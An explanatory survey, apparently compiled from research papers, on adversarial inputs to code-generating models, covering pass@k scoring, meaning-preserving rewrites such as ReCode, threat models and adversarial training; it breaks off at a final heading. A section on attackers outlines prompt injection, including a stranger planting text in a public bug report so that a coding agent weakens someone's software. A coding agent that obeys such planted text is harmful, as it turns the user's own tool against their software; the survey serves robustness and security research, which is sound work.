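# Adversarial examples against code-generating models: what they are for and how the failures they show are disclosed

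## Adversarial inputs to code-generating models and the three reasons for building them

A code-generating model is a language model that writes code from a description in ordinary language, surrounding code, or both. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) described an early and influential one, OpenAI's Codex, a GPT model further trained on 159 gigabytes of Python files from the code-hosting site GitHub. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems on the first attempt. By late 2025, success rates on the same set had passed 95%, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). By then, such models were also running in commercial tools like GitHub Copilot, which completes code while a programmer types.

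A coding agent is a code-generating model that also reads files, runs commands and edits a project over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI are coding agents that carry out tasks a developer gives them from the command line. Much of what an agent reads comes from someone other than its user, which is the important difference when studying failures.

An adversarial input is one built or selected to make a model fail. Most papers use the term "adversarial example", which comes from image recognition, where researchers found that they could change the label a classifier gave a picture by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, requires a "modified testing sample", so there has to be an original. *Motivating the Rules of the Game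 for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a wider definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, including one written from scratch. It also describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker feeds in ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. The wider definition suits code better, since much of the research consists of finding awkward requests rather than corrupting good ones.

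### Letting the tests decide

Researchers who attack chatbots have trouble measuring their success because whether an answer counts as harmful is a matter of opinion, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*. They usually use another language model to judge the answers. These automated judges perform worse than human ones, and attackers may be able to fool them too. Many set-ups also count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless.

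Code can also be judged by running it. A generated program is functionally correct if it passes the tests for its task, which compare its outputs on known inputs with the right answers. Chen and colleagues argued for this standard over the older practice of measuring how closely the generated text resembles a reference solution. Resemblance doesn't work as a measure because so many different programs can do the same job. When they plotted BLEU, a common resemblance score, for correct and incorrect Codex programs, the two groups overlapped so much that the score could not separate them. They also pointed out that programmers already judge each other's code by whether it passes tests.

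Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already held solutions to many existing exercises. They ran every generated program in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the host machine and the network, because nobody knows in advance what such a program will do.

One complication is that these models sample their output. The same description can yield a correct program on one draw and a broken one on the next. The standard metric, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. To estimate it, researchers generate n programs per problem (n at least as large as k), count the c programs that pass, and average the following over all problems:

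$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that k programs, picked at random from the n, are all failures. If 3 programs out of 10 pass, pass@1 is 0.3. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five programs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler estimate, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, which gives 0.83, is biased. They used n = 200 to keep their estimate steady. At k = 1, the formula reduces to the share of programs that pass, which recent work such as *CodeForge-MA* (2026) still uses as its primary metric.

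Whether an input counts as breaking a model can depend on k, the number of samples drawn per problem. Codex-S, a Codex variant trained further on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 77.5% with a hundred, so an input that defeats a model at k = 1 may not defeat it at k = 100. Pass@k also counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples is correct. A high pass@100 therefore doesn't rule out rare dangerous programs, where the worst sample matters.

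How objective this is depends on the tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) extended HumanEval with 80 times as many test cases and repaired some incorrect reference solutions. Almost every score dropped, by as much as 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100, so the original tests had passed incorrect programs. Tests of this kind also check only what a program returns. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) lists what they leave out, including security vulnerabilities and maintainability. A login function can handle every password in the test suite correctly and still be open to a break-in. Security studies therefore need a second measure, the vulnerability rate, which is the share of generated programs that contain a given weakness, typically one from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses.

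### Changing the words and keeping the task

A researcher has to know the correct answer before calling an output a failure. The convenient way to get one is to start from a task with a known solution and apply a meaning-preserving change, which is a rewording, renaming or restructuring that keeps the correct answer the same.

Take a problem from HumanEval. The model receives a non-empty list of integers and must return "the sum of all of the odd elements that are in even positions". Three examples follow, among them that the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12. A single sample from the largest Codex model had a 17% chance of getting this right. Now reword it:

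> You get a list with at least one whole number in it. Add up every odd number that sits at an even position and give back the total.

A programming problem can be almost completely reworded while the three examples beneath it stay the same. The same program is still correct, and the original tests still apply. If a model reliably passes those tests with the first wording but fails them with the second, its success depended on the phrasing.

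The examples below the task description show what "even positions" means, which is otherwise ambiguous because programmers usually count from zero and other people count from one. Counting from zero, the 5 and the 7 are at even positions, and they add up to 12. Counting from one, the even positions hold 8 and 1, and the answer would be 1 because only the 1 is odd. Without the examples, the reworded task has two defensible solutions, so a program marked as a failure might be correct. If the examples are left out and "odd" is replaced with "even", the task requires a different program.

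*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out the classic definition of an adversarial example in image research, which allows any altered input within a small distance of the original, on the assumption that a small change cannot alter the true label. For code-generating models, the size of an edit to the task description is a poor guide to whether the task is still the same, so somebody has to check that the meaning hasn't changed.

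The check is easier to automate inside program code. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) renames variables and functions and gives three conditions for doing so safely: the program must define the name locally, every reference to it must change together, and the program must not use the name to look things up while running or to communicate with other software. The paper then compares the syntax trees of the two versions to confirm that only the names differ. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) includes ReCode, a benchmark with more than 30 natural transformations of descriptions, names, syntax and formatting.

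Experiments that skip this step measure something other than programming ability. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) deliberately made task descriptions ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Pass@1 fell by 25 to 30% on average for ambiguous descriptions, by 20 to 25% for incomplete ones and by up to 40% for contradictory ones. These results are useful because real requests often have the same flaws. But no program can satisfy a contradictory description, so failing the original tests after reading one doesn't show that a model is bad at programming. The model's mistake, if it made one, was writing code instead of asking a question.

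### Who the attacker is

A threat model defines who the attacker is, and Carlini and colleagues break it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be one particular wrong output (a targeted attack) or any wrong output. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, meaning complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can at best send queries and see the replies. Capabilities are what the attacker is allowed to change. Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model even for work unrelated to security, because a robustness claim without one is either impossible to refute or trivially false. An attacker with enough freedom could edit the model's weights.

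*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes malicious users, who type the harmful input themselves, from malicious third parties, who plant it in material that an honest user's system will later read. For language models, this distinction matters more than the ones above. The third party's method is called prompt injection, in which the model follows text in the material it reads as an instruction. Unlike a malicious user, a third party may have to hide the attack from anyone else who reads the material.

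The same paper notes that a chatbot application inserts fixed markers between the user's message and the model's reply, so an attacker never controls the last text the model reads before it starts writing. In code completion the attacker probably can, because the model continues from wherever the existing text stops. Assuming that the attacker has this control may therefore be realistic for code completion, even though it is too generous to the attacker for a chatbot.

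### Three reasons, and a loose fit

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues gave three common reasons for building adversarial inputs. They were writing about defences for machine learning in general, mostly image classifiers, but the reasons also apply to code-generating models with some adjustment.

The first reason Carlini and colleagues give is to defend a system against an adversary who will attack it. If someone benefits from a system's misbehaviour, someone will try to cause it. Their examples are malware that has to look benign and spam that has to reach an inbox. For code-generating models, the equivalent is attacking a model as an adversary would, for instance to find out whether an outsider could get a commercial assistant to write insecure code. The match is close, but the emphasis differs. Carlini and colleagues are concerned with testing defences, whereas much work on coding tools demonstrates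 an attack and leaves the defence to the vendor.

Another reason is to test the worst case, which is useful even if nobody expects a real attacker. Random trials are bad at finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion runs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. A determined adversary deliberately searches for failures, so if even they find none, that is strong evidence that ordinary bad luck will not break the system either.

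For code, the nearest counterpart to worst-case testing is exposing foreseeable failures, which somebody could have predicted from how a model was trained or will be used, before anyone observed them. Both concern harm without malice, but they are only loosely similar. Carlini and colleagues want protection against "unforeseen randomness", which is close to the opposite of foreseeable. A worst-case search can also return an input that no user would ever type, while the typical foreseeable failure is mundane and frequent. Finding the worst case shows how bad failures can get but not how often bad ones happen, which is usually the more urgent question for users.

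In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) distinguish adversarial robustness, which concerns an attacker, from operational robustness, which concerns conditions that vary naturally, as when a self-driving car must cope with rain as well as sunshine. They use the attackers' method to measure operational robustness. For each coding task, they generate variants of the description, sort them by distance from the original, and test outward from the nearest until the model fails. They record the distances of both the first failure and the last success before it, because wordings are discrete and there may be no variant between the two. Robustness was lower for complex tasks and for advanced topics such as multi-threading. The models tested were old, including Codex and Llama 2, so their ranking is of little use now, but the procedure would work on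 any model.

The third reason is to measure progress towards human-level ability. In 2019, image classifiers could beat people on ordinary pictures but drop to random guessing on adversarial ones, where even an uninformed person would have done far better. Carlini and colleagues took this as a sign that machines and people make decisions differently, and treated robustness as a measure of progress separate from accuracy.

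For code, the corresponding aim is to test generalisation, meaning whether the model performs correctly on inputs that differ from those it saw in training. The fit is again imperfect, because generalisation is a relation between training inputs and new ones, and it can be studied without human participants. Comparing models with humans adds a complication, since people are not a fixed standard of robustness. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared small models with results from an earlier study in which 50 computer science undergraduates predicted the output of short functions. With misleading variable names, human accuracy fell from 40.5% to 38.0%, while the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63.8% to 51.8%.

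The model's score fell by 12 points on code with misleading names, a much larger drop than the students', but it still outscored them on that code. Whether the model seems "human-level" therefore depends on whether one compares the drops or the scores. The most experienced students scored higher with misleading names (55.6%) than with honest ones (40.5%), which Le and colleagues interpret as a sign that experts rely on structure rather than names. The model's drop is evidence that it relied on names. That conclusion requires the model's own score on the unaltered code, while the students' scores are helpful but not necessary.

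Researchers do not agree on the list of reasons for building adversarial inputs. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues named only two primary ones, to test models against real adversaries and to understand their worst-case behaviour. Rando and colleagues also give two, to study real-world vulnerabilities and to advance scientific understanding. They ask researchers to state which purpose each paper serves and reviewers to judge the paper by that purpose.

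### The purpose fixes the method

Carlini and colleagues observe that a paper about stopping a real adversary with no direct access to the model from fooling a spam filter needs a very different evaluation from one about the worst-case behaviour of a car's vision system. Likewise, for code-generating models, which inputs are fair, what counts as a failure and which numbers a reader needs all depend on why the adversarial inputs were built.

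| Purpose | Inputs allowed | What counts as a failure | What must be reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing generalisation | Meaning-preserving changes to tasks with a known solution | Programs pass the tests on the original wording and fail them on the changed one | Scores before and after, the value of k, and how the researchers checked that the meaning survived |
| Exposing foreseeable failures | Requests that real users would plausibly make | A wrong or insecure program in response to an ordinary request | How often it happens, and where the requests came from |
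| Defeating a model | Anything the threat model lets the attacker change | The outcome the attacker wants, possibly just once | The attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, the number of attempts, the success rate, and the result with no attack |

Mixing up the rows can easily lead to bad science. In their hardest condition, Shen and colleagues take misleading names from an unrelated program. Few programmers would name things that way, but that doesn't matter for a test of generalisation, because the point is to set names against structure and see which the model follows. Quoting the resulting drop in accuracy as the rate at which models misread code in everyday use would treat a result from the first row as if it belonged in the second.

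It is just as easy to make the opposite error and declare a model secure because a thousand ordinary requests produced no insecure programs. That result describes the model's average behavior with well-meaning users, while an attacker looks for the one request in a million that produces an insecure program and then repeats it.

Sampling can make the comparison in the first row misleading. If a model passes a task 60% of the time, about a quarter of comparisons that use one sample per wording will show a success on the original and a failure on the new one, even when the wording makes no difference. Both wordings therefore need many samples.

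### The demand for a plausible attack

A paper that justifies its work on security grounds also needs to show that real attackers face the limits it assumes. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed many papers on defending image classifiers against tiny changes to pixels, most of which cited security as their motivation. Well over fifty of them assumed that the attacker receives a random image and may alter it only very slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real-world attackers bound by these rules and could not find a convincing example.

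Their best-known example is from several papers that imagined an attacker subtly altering a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. This takes skill and effort, and may not work on the actual car. Knocking the sign over is easier and more reliable. Signs also blow over in the wind, so cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. If an attacker would choose an easier way to reach the same goal, we learn little about security from studying the harder one.

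From this comes their demand: anyone who studies a set of rules in the name of security must supply at least one sufficiently motivating example of an attack that fits them. They are not asking for a full investigation. A rough outline will do, provided it is an honest attempt, and they call that the bare minimum. To help, they sort attackers by what they are free to submit:

- a change nobody could distinguish from the original
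- any change that preserves the content
- any input that looks unsuspicious
- any input that carries a required payload, as spam must carry its advertisement
- anything at all

Someone who streams a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter belongs in the second group. They can crop the picture as crudely as they like, because their viewers also want the stream to get past the filter.

One plausible attacker of a coding agent is a stranger who can write somewhere the agent will read, such as a public bug report, and who gains if the agent then weakens somebody's software. The text has to look unsuspicious if a maintainer also reads the report, but otherwise the stranger can write anything. This scenario passes the plausibility test, unlike the example of the subtly altered stop sign, and researchers have tried similar attacks on commercial tools.

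Not everybody accepts the demand in full. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-perturbation setting is "highly limited", but argue that it is worth studying because a model that fails there will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both that paper and the 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues, added a note to the 2018 paper saying that basic research on small perturbations may benefit security later. The two positions are closer than they look. Gilmer and colleagues do not object to studying odd failures for their own sake, and they suggest that much of the work would be better presented as a contribution to machine learning. They object to using the word "security" for work that involves no attacker.

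The habit continued after the criticism. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases of supposed real-world attacks on machine learning. Some required the attacker to ignore an easier way to reach the same goal, some would not have given the attacker what he wanted, and others were demonstrations by academics, where it was unclear who would want to carry out such attacks.

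### One misspelled description

Suppose someone types the odd-numbers task from HumanEval in a hurry and gets four or five letters wrong, and the model returns a program that fails the tests. What we learn from the failure depends on why we were testing the model.

*Code Roulette* (2025) found that keyboard typos in task descriptions changed the code that models wrote far more than synonyms or paraphrases did. As the rate of typos rose, the similarity between the new code and the original fell quickly, to about 0.3. This is good evidence of a foreseeable failure, because people mistype all the time and the person harmed is an ordinary user making an ordinary request. However, at the highest rates the descriptions were essentially unreadable, and no hurried user would produce them. Similarity also doesn't measure correctness, since two quite different programs can both be right. To complete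 the case, a researcher would add typos at the rate people make them and run tests on the resulting code.

A failure caused by a typo in the prompt is middling evidence about generalisation. If a human reader would correct the typo without noticing, the meaning is preserved and the failure is real. But the failure may come from how the model reads the sentence rather than from its programming ability, and rewording the prompt without typos would separate the two better. Some typos also change the task, such as one that turns "add" into "odd".

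A misspelled request that leads the model to write a broken program is close to worthless as proof that an attacker can defeat the model. Gilmer and colleagues praise earlier work on spammers who misspell telltale words to get past a filter, because those spammers profit from the misspelling. A developer who mistypes a request harms only himself. An outsider could be the attacker if he were able to edit the description before the agent reads it, but he would have little reason to add spelling mistakes when he could write an instruction of his own.

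## Inputs that test whether a model generalises

Researchers test whether a code-generating model generalises by changing the wording, names or layout of a task it can solve, without changing the correct answer. They then run the original tests on the program the model writes for the changed task. A failure suggests that the model depended on something other than the task, though researchers must first rule out a few ordinary explanations.

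Software engineers call this procedure metamorphic testing and have used it on compilers and web services. It helps when nobody knows the right output for a given input, a common difficulty they call the oracle problem. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the procedure with the sine function. A tester may not know the sine of 2, but it has to equal the sine of π − 2, so a program that returns different values for the two has a bug. The review covers 45 papers that apply the idea to models of code, under names that include adversarial attacks, counterfactual examples and obfuscation.

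For a model that labels code, say as vulnerable or safe, the researcher can compare the two labels. For a model that generates programs, the researcher has to run the tests on them instead, which also catches a model that is consistently wrong.

Which changes are harmless depends on the task. Asgari and colleagues note that changing a whole number in a program is fair if the model only has to infer types, because the answer is still "integer". It would not be fair if the model had to predict the program's output, which could change with the number.

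### ReCode

The usual starting point for code generation is ReCode, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, built on HumanEval and on MBPP, a larger set of short Python exercises. They change a prompt in one of four places:

- the description, with typos, random capitals, synonyms, different tenses, or a translation into German and back
- the function's name, for instance from `find_char_long` to `findCharLong`
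- the syntax of code already in the prompt, by renaming a variable, turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, writing `b > a` for `a < b`, or inserting a loop that never runs
- the layout, with extra blank lines, tabs for spaces, or a long line split in two

The last two can only be applied to existing code, so their prompts include the first half of a reference solution for the model to finish.

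Wang and colleagues chose to make random changes rather than search for the edits that would most reduce a particular model's performance, because such a search takes a lot of computation and tends to produce unnatural text. A search would presumably find more failures. They also left unchanged any word in the description that names a variable, function or type in the code. Otherwise, a random swap of characters could turn "a list a[][]" into "a list [a][]".

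The largest model tested, CodeGen with 16 billion parameters, wrote a correct function when the prompt called it `remove_lowercase`, but when the name was `removeLowercase`, its function converted the string to lower case instead. Another model, InCoder, had to write code that checks whether all the numbers in a list are different. Its code was correct with the original wording, but when the prompt had been translated into another language and back, the model wrote "not equal" where it needed "equal".

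### Scoring the worst case

Wang and colleagues make s random versions of each prompt, usually five, and give the model credit for a problem only if its program is correct for all of them. They call the resulting score Robust Pass:

$$\text{RP}_s@k = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \frac{\binom{n-r_x}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This is the pass@k formula with a stricter count. N is the number of problems. The model writes n programs for each version of problem x, and r_x is the number of rounds, out of n, in which it got every version right. Two more metrics compare this with the original prompts. Robust Drop is the relative loss:

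$$\text{RD}_s@k = \frac{\text{pass@}k - \text{RP}_s@k}{\text{pass@}k}$$

With one program per prompt, Robust Relative is the fraction of problems whose result changes, from solved to failed or from failed to solved, on at least one version.

Suppose a model writes one program per prompt for ten problems, each with five rewordings. It solves eight problems as written. Five of those eight also pass under all five rewordings, and the other three fail under at least one. The two problems it fails as written also fail under at least one rewording each. Robust Pass counts every problem that passes under all five rewordings, even if it failed as written, so here it is 5 out of 10, or 50%. Robust Drop is (80 − 50)/80, or 37.5%. If only one of the two problems that failed as written passes under some rewording, the result changes for four problems in total, and Robust Relative is 40%.

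These are the HumanEval results for the 16-billion-parameter CodeGen model specialised in Python:

| Where the change falls | Solved as written | Solved in every version | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 30.5% | 12.8% | 58% |
| Function name | 30.5% | 21.3% | 30% |
| Code syntax | 54.9% | 15.9% | 71% |
| Layout | 54.9% | 35.4% | 36% |

The original scores are higher in the last two rows because the model receives half of the solution. On MBPP, syntax changes lowered the same model's score from 57.1% to 3.8%.

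The table applies a stricter test than the worked example, which has only five versions. A model gets credit in the first row only if it writes a correct program for all five versions of each of ten kinds of change, fifty in all. A model with an independent 95% chance of success on each version would get all fifty right about 8% of the time. The figures therefore measure how often a model makes no mistakes at all, and 58% greatly overstates how much rewording a request typically hurts performance.

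The rewordings also helped in some cases, so a benchmark's original phrasing is not necessarily the best one. Rewording the descriptions changed the result on 58 of the 164 problems, a Robust Relative of 35.4%. The model had solved only 50 problems as written, so at least 8 of the 58 changes were from failure to success.

### ReCode in other languages

ReCode used only Python, and some wrong programs passed HumanEval's original tests. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025) applies 28 of ReCode's changes to Java, C++ and JavaScript and raises the average number of tests per task from about 7 to more than 700. It evaluates smaller versions of CodeGen and InCoder, both from 2022.

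The main finding held, since altered prompts lowered the worst-case scores in all three languages. CodeGen also kept a small lead over InCoder at the same size. The benefit of larger models was less consistent. Increasing CodeGen from 2 to 6 billion parameters raised its worst-case score for altered descriptions from 5% to 6% in JavaScript but lowered it from 7% to 5% in Java. With 164 problems, a difference of one or two percentage points is only a few programs.

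ReCode also found that syntax changes do the most damage. In the new study that was true only in C++, but the two studies combine their results differently. Wang and colleagues require a model to succeed on every kind of syntax change, while Rabbi and colleagues average over the kinds. This makes a large difference because one change is much worse than the rest. When completing Java code, the 6-billion-parameter CodeGen model solved 55% of the problems with the code unaltered, between 31% and 37% after five of the syntax changes, and 7% after dead code (code that never runs) was inserted. Under ReCode's rule, its syntax score could not exceed 7%, and syntax changes would again appear to do the most damage. It may be more accurate to say that these models coped badly with dead code.

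Large relative drops can also be misleading when the original score is small. The smallest InCoder model, for example, shows a 90% relative drop in Java when the description changes, but it had solved only 4 of the 164 problems before the change. For changes to function names, the drop was statistically significant at the 5% level in only 3 of the 12 combinations of model and language.

### Problems retold as stories

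*Chain-of-Code Collapse* (Roh, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) tests more recent models. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrote 100 problems in the style of LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. It rewrote each problem in seven ways: turning it into a story, turning it into a game, moving it to a new domain (an array of numbers might become a list of salaries), changing the examples, adding irrelevant constraints, and reversing the objective in a mild or a strong form. Nine models then attempted the rewritten problems, writing one program for each.

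The abstract reports drops of up to 42.1 percentage points and gains of up to 35.3, and the paper concludes that storytelling often helps. Its own results by difficulty level don't support this. The percentages imply 33 easy, 50 medium and 17 hard problems, which makes it possible to add up how many each model solved:

| Model | Original | As a story | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 94 | −1 |
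| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90 | 41 | −49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 88 | 81 | −7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83 | 80 | −3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 71 | 67 | −4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 59 | 61 | +2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 54 | 48 | −6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40 | 34 | −6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 22 | +3 |

The paper's summary table shows a gain of 20.7 points from storytelling for Qwen2.5-Coder, but the breakdown shows a gain of 2. For Llama, the two figures are 25.7 and 3. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch. If the breakdown is right, storytelling made little difference to eight of the nine models and halved the score of the ninth.

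The stories may not all preserve the original task. Llama was instructed to add only a narrative frame and leave the input, output, examples and constraints unchanged. If it did, the formal problem statement is still there and a solver can skip the story. But Llama could solve only 19 of the 100 problems itself, so it is not an ideal editor for them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same model whose accuracy then fell by half, checked the stories by scoring them from 1 to 10. The average score was 8.89, which suggests that most were faithful and some were not.

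The other models' results are better evidence that the stories were still solvable. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 94 of them, so nearly all must contain enough information to solve the original problem, unless Gemini reproduced memorised solutions to well-known puzzles. It may have done this on one reversed problem, where the task was to find the smallest possible value and Gemini's program computed the largest, as the familiar version requires. Still, damaged stories are unlikely to explain Claude's 49-point drop, because eight other models did about as well as before on the same texts. Roh and colleagues found that Claude's programs were often simpler, incomplete and without comments after the rewrites. A drop this large in only one model could also come from the way the experiment prompted it or extracted its code, and researchers would have to rule that out before drawing conclusions about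 its reasoning.

Some of the other rewrites preserved the task less well. Irrelevant constraints lowered every model's score by 2 to 64 points on the same recount, but had a preservation score of only 3.82. One such constraint is that the input is a palindrome. A programmer who believes this may sensibly write a program that works only for palindromes and would fail the original tests.

The problems with reversed objectives were flawed because they often kept the original tests. One problem asks how many passengers are older than 60, and its strong reversal asks how many are 60 or younger. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek wrote correct programs for the reversed question and failed the tests, while Qwen2.5-Coder passed with a program that still counted passengers over 60. Roh and colleagues acknowledge the misaligned tests in their analysis but still cite the low scores as a sign that models cannot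 reverse a goal, even though a model can score low on such tests by doing what the prompt asked.

### Exchanging the names of built-in functions

Rewording a task tests whether a model can handle unfamiliar language. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) instead tests whether models can follow a rule of programming. Python lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, `len` prints and `print` measures length. A programmer can follow this simple rule with a little care, but nearly all Python code uses the two names with their original meanings.

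They collected 1,000 functions from 559 GitHub repositories, each with a description and at least two built-in functions in its body. For each function, they built a prompt from a line that swaps two of the built-in names, the function's header and its description. They then compared two continuations: the original body, which is wrong after the swap, and the same body with the two names exchanged, which is right. They computed the probability each model assigned to the two continuations and counted how often each one was more probable, so the models didn't have to write any code.

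Guessing would give 50%, but every model scored zero, so this was a systematic preference for the usual code. In some families the preference grew stronger with size, which is called inverse scaling. The correlation between size and loss was 0.97 for GPT-3 and 0.94 for Meta's OPT models. The paper's title is broader than its results, though. The CodeGen models, which had trained on code, showed a mostly flat trend, Google's FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend, and the two Codex models showed the opposite trend.

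Chat models don't reveal these probabilities, so the researchers showed them both programs and asked which was correct. Two early Claude models picked the right one 10 to 18% of the time, and the larger one did better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow associations and that scaling alone will not fix this. Memorisation could also explain some of the inverse scaling. The wrong continuation is always the function's original body, taken from a public repository with at least 100 stars, so the models may well have seen it in training, and larger models memorise more. Repeating the experiment with newly written functions would separate memory of particular functions from a general habit of using `len` for length.

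The results stop at GPT-4 and don't establish how a current model would do. The models also couldn't run any code. A coding agent that wrote `print(len(x))` after the swap would get an error message when it ran the line. The nearest recent evidence is Le, Nguyen and Nguyen's comparison with computer science students, in which misleading names lowered a small reasoning model's accuracy but didn't override everything else.

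### Other reasons for a drop

A lower score after a meaning-preserving change is evidence of poor generalisation only if nothing else explains it. Each of the four main alternative explanations needs its own control.

The model may have memorised the benchmark, in which case its original score is too high and its score on the altered version may be an accurate measure of its ability. Mouselinos, Malinowski and Michalewski (2023), in *A Simple, Yet Effective Approach to Finding Biases in Code Generation*, looked for memorisation by replacing each function's name with "func", both in the header and in the examples. Scores fell by 19% on average, and they infer that models use the name to retrieve similar code from training. The result suggests memorisation but doesn't establish it, because a good function name also tells a human reader what to write. A cleaner control is to apply the same changes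 to problems written after the model's training ended. If the drop in score disappears on the new problems, the model had memorised the old ones, and if it remains, the dependence on wording is more general.

A model may fail on an altered prompt because the alteration changed the prompt's meaning. Wang and colleagues showed pairs of original and altered prompts to five people who knew Python, and in 90% of the pairs a majority judged the meaning exactly preserved. The remaining 10% matter more under worst-case scoring, which counts a failure on any version as a failure on the problem. If one version in ten is unfaithful, the chance that five random versions are all faithful is 59%, and for fifty versions it is about half a percent. The true effect is smaller, since many of the flawed versions changed the meaning only slightly and most prompts still contain worked examples. But one of ReCode's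 sample sentences asks for all words "which equal at least 4 character long in a chain", where the original said "are" and "string", and failing on that prompt is weak evidence about a model's programming ability.

Automatic checks take less work than human ones but are weaker. Mouselinos and colleagues also deleted keywords from descriptions, but only where a related word elsewhere in the prompt made the lost information recoverable. They then had a language model rate how plausible the altered prompts were as text, and found them at least 94% similar to the originals on that scale. But plausible text can describe a different task. A stronger check is to give the altered prompt to a competent programmer who hasn't seen the original and see whether their program passes the tests. Researchers could limit the work by doing this only for the prompts where a model fails.

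Weak tests can also create or hide a drop. A model might write a wrong program for both wordings, but the tests might catch the mistake only in the second. In one case from Rabbi and colleagues, a program for Fibonacci numbers passed the original tests but ran out of time on the 90th number because it kept recomputing the same values. To control for this, researchers can run the programs from both wordings through stronger tests. When Rabbi and colleagues did this, the relative drops in Java and JavaScript mostly moved by six points or less in either direction, and most of those in C++ grew, so weak tests did not cause the drops in these experiments.

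The remaining explanation is chance, and worst-case scoring magnifies it. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time regardless of wording will solve all five rewordings of it 59% of the time, which looks like a relative drop of 34% even though the wording had no effect. Wang and colleagues avoid random draws by always taking the model's most probable next word. That makes the result repeatable, but if two programs are almost equally probable, any edit can change which one the model writes. A fair control is to sample five programs from the unaltered prompt, apply the same all-or-nothing rule, and compare the score with that for five rewordings.

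Rabbi and colleagues also scored their results with a looser rule, under which a problem counts if three of the five versions pass. When the 6-billion-parameter CodeGen model was given altered descriptions, this rule reduced the relative drop from 68% to 22% in Java and from 44% to 7% in C++. Most of the apparent fragility was therefore occasional failure, which may still matter a great deal to a user who asks only once.

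### Training on altered inputs

If changed inputs make a model fail, an obvious remedy is to train on them. This is called adversarial training. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, did it for models that read the body of a function and predict its name, which is an easier task than writing code. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters w to make its average loss L small. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst altered version of each program:

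$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{q \in Q^k} L(w, q(x), y)\right]$$

Here x is a program, y is its correct name, and Q^k contains every sequence of k changes from a fixed list of eight kinds, including renaming variables, adding code that never runs and inserting print statements. Many of these changes leave a gap to fill, such as the new variable name, and the method uses the model's gradients to choose the word that most worsens the prediction.

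Eight types of change can form 8⁵, or about 33,000, sequences of five, far too many to try on every program during training. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore trained on single changes and tested on sequences of five. On one Java dataset, the five-change attack lowered a normally trained model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 32.3 to 9.8. The adversarially trained model scored higher even without an attack, at 37.8, and fell only to 29.7 under attack. The benefit depended heavily on the type of model. Against single changes, adversarial training raised the score under attack by an average of 74% for a model that processes code as a sequence of words, and by 27% for one that samples paths through the syntax tree.

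Fine-tuning code-generating models on altered problems has so far brought only small gains. Mouselinos and colleagues fine-tuned CodeParrot, a small open model, on MBPP problems with names, keywords or examples removed, and tested it on HumanEval problems altered in the same ways. With the function's name removed, the largest version's pass@100 rose from 12.5% to 13.8%. Its score on unaltered problems stayed at 17.8%. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the alterations brought no real improvement, so the gain came from the alterations.

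The two experiments show that training can carry over to longer sequences of changes and to different problems. But both test the model on the same kinds of changes it was trained on, so a model could do well by learning to ignore those particular changes. A direct test would leave one kind out of training, for example by training on renamed variables and reworded descriptions and then testing on dead code. Until someone runs that test on a model that writes programs, a robustness score after adversarial training is best read as applying only to the kinds of changes used in training.

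### Whether stronger models are more robust

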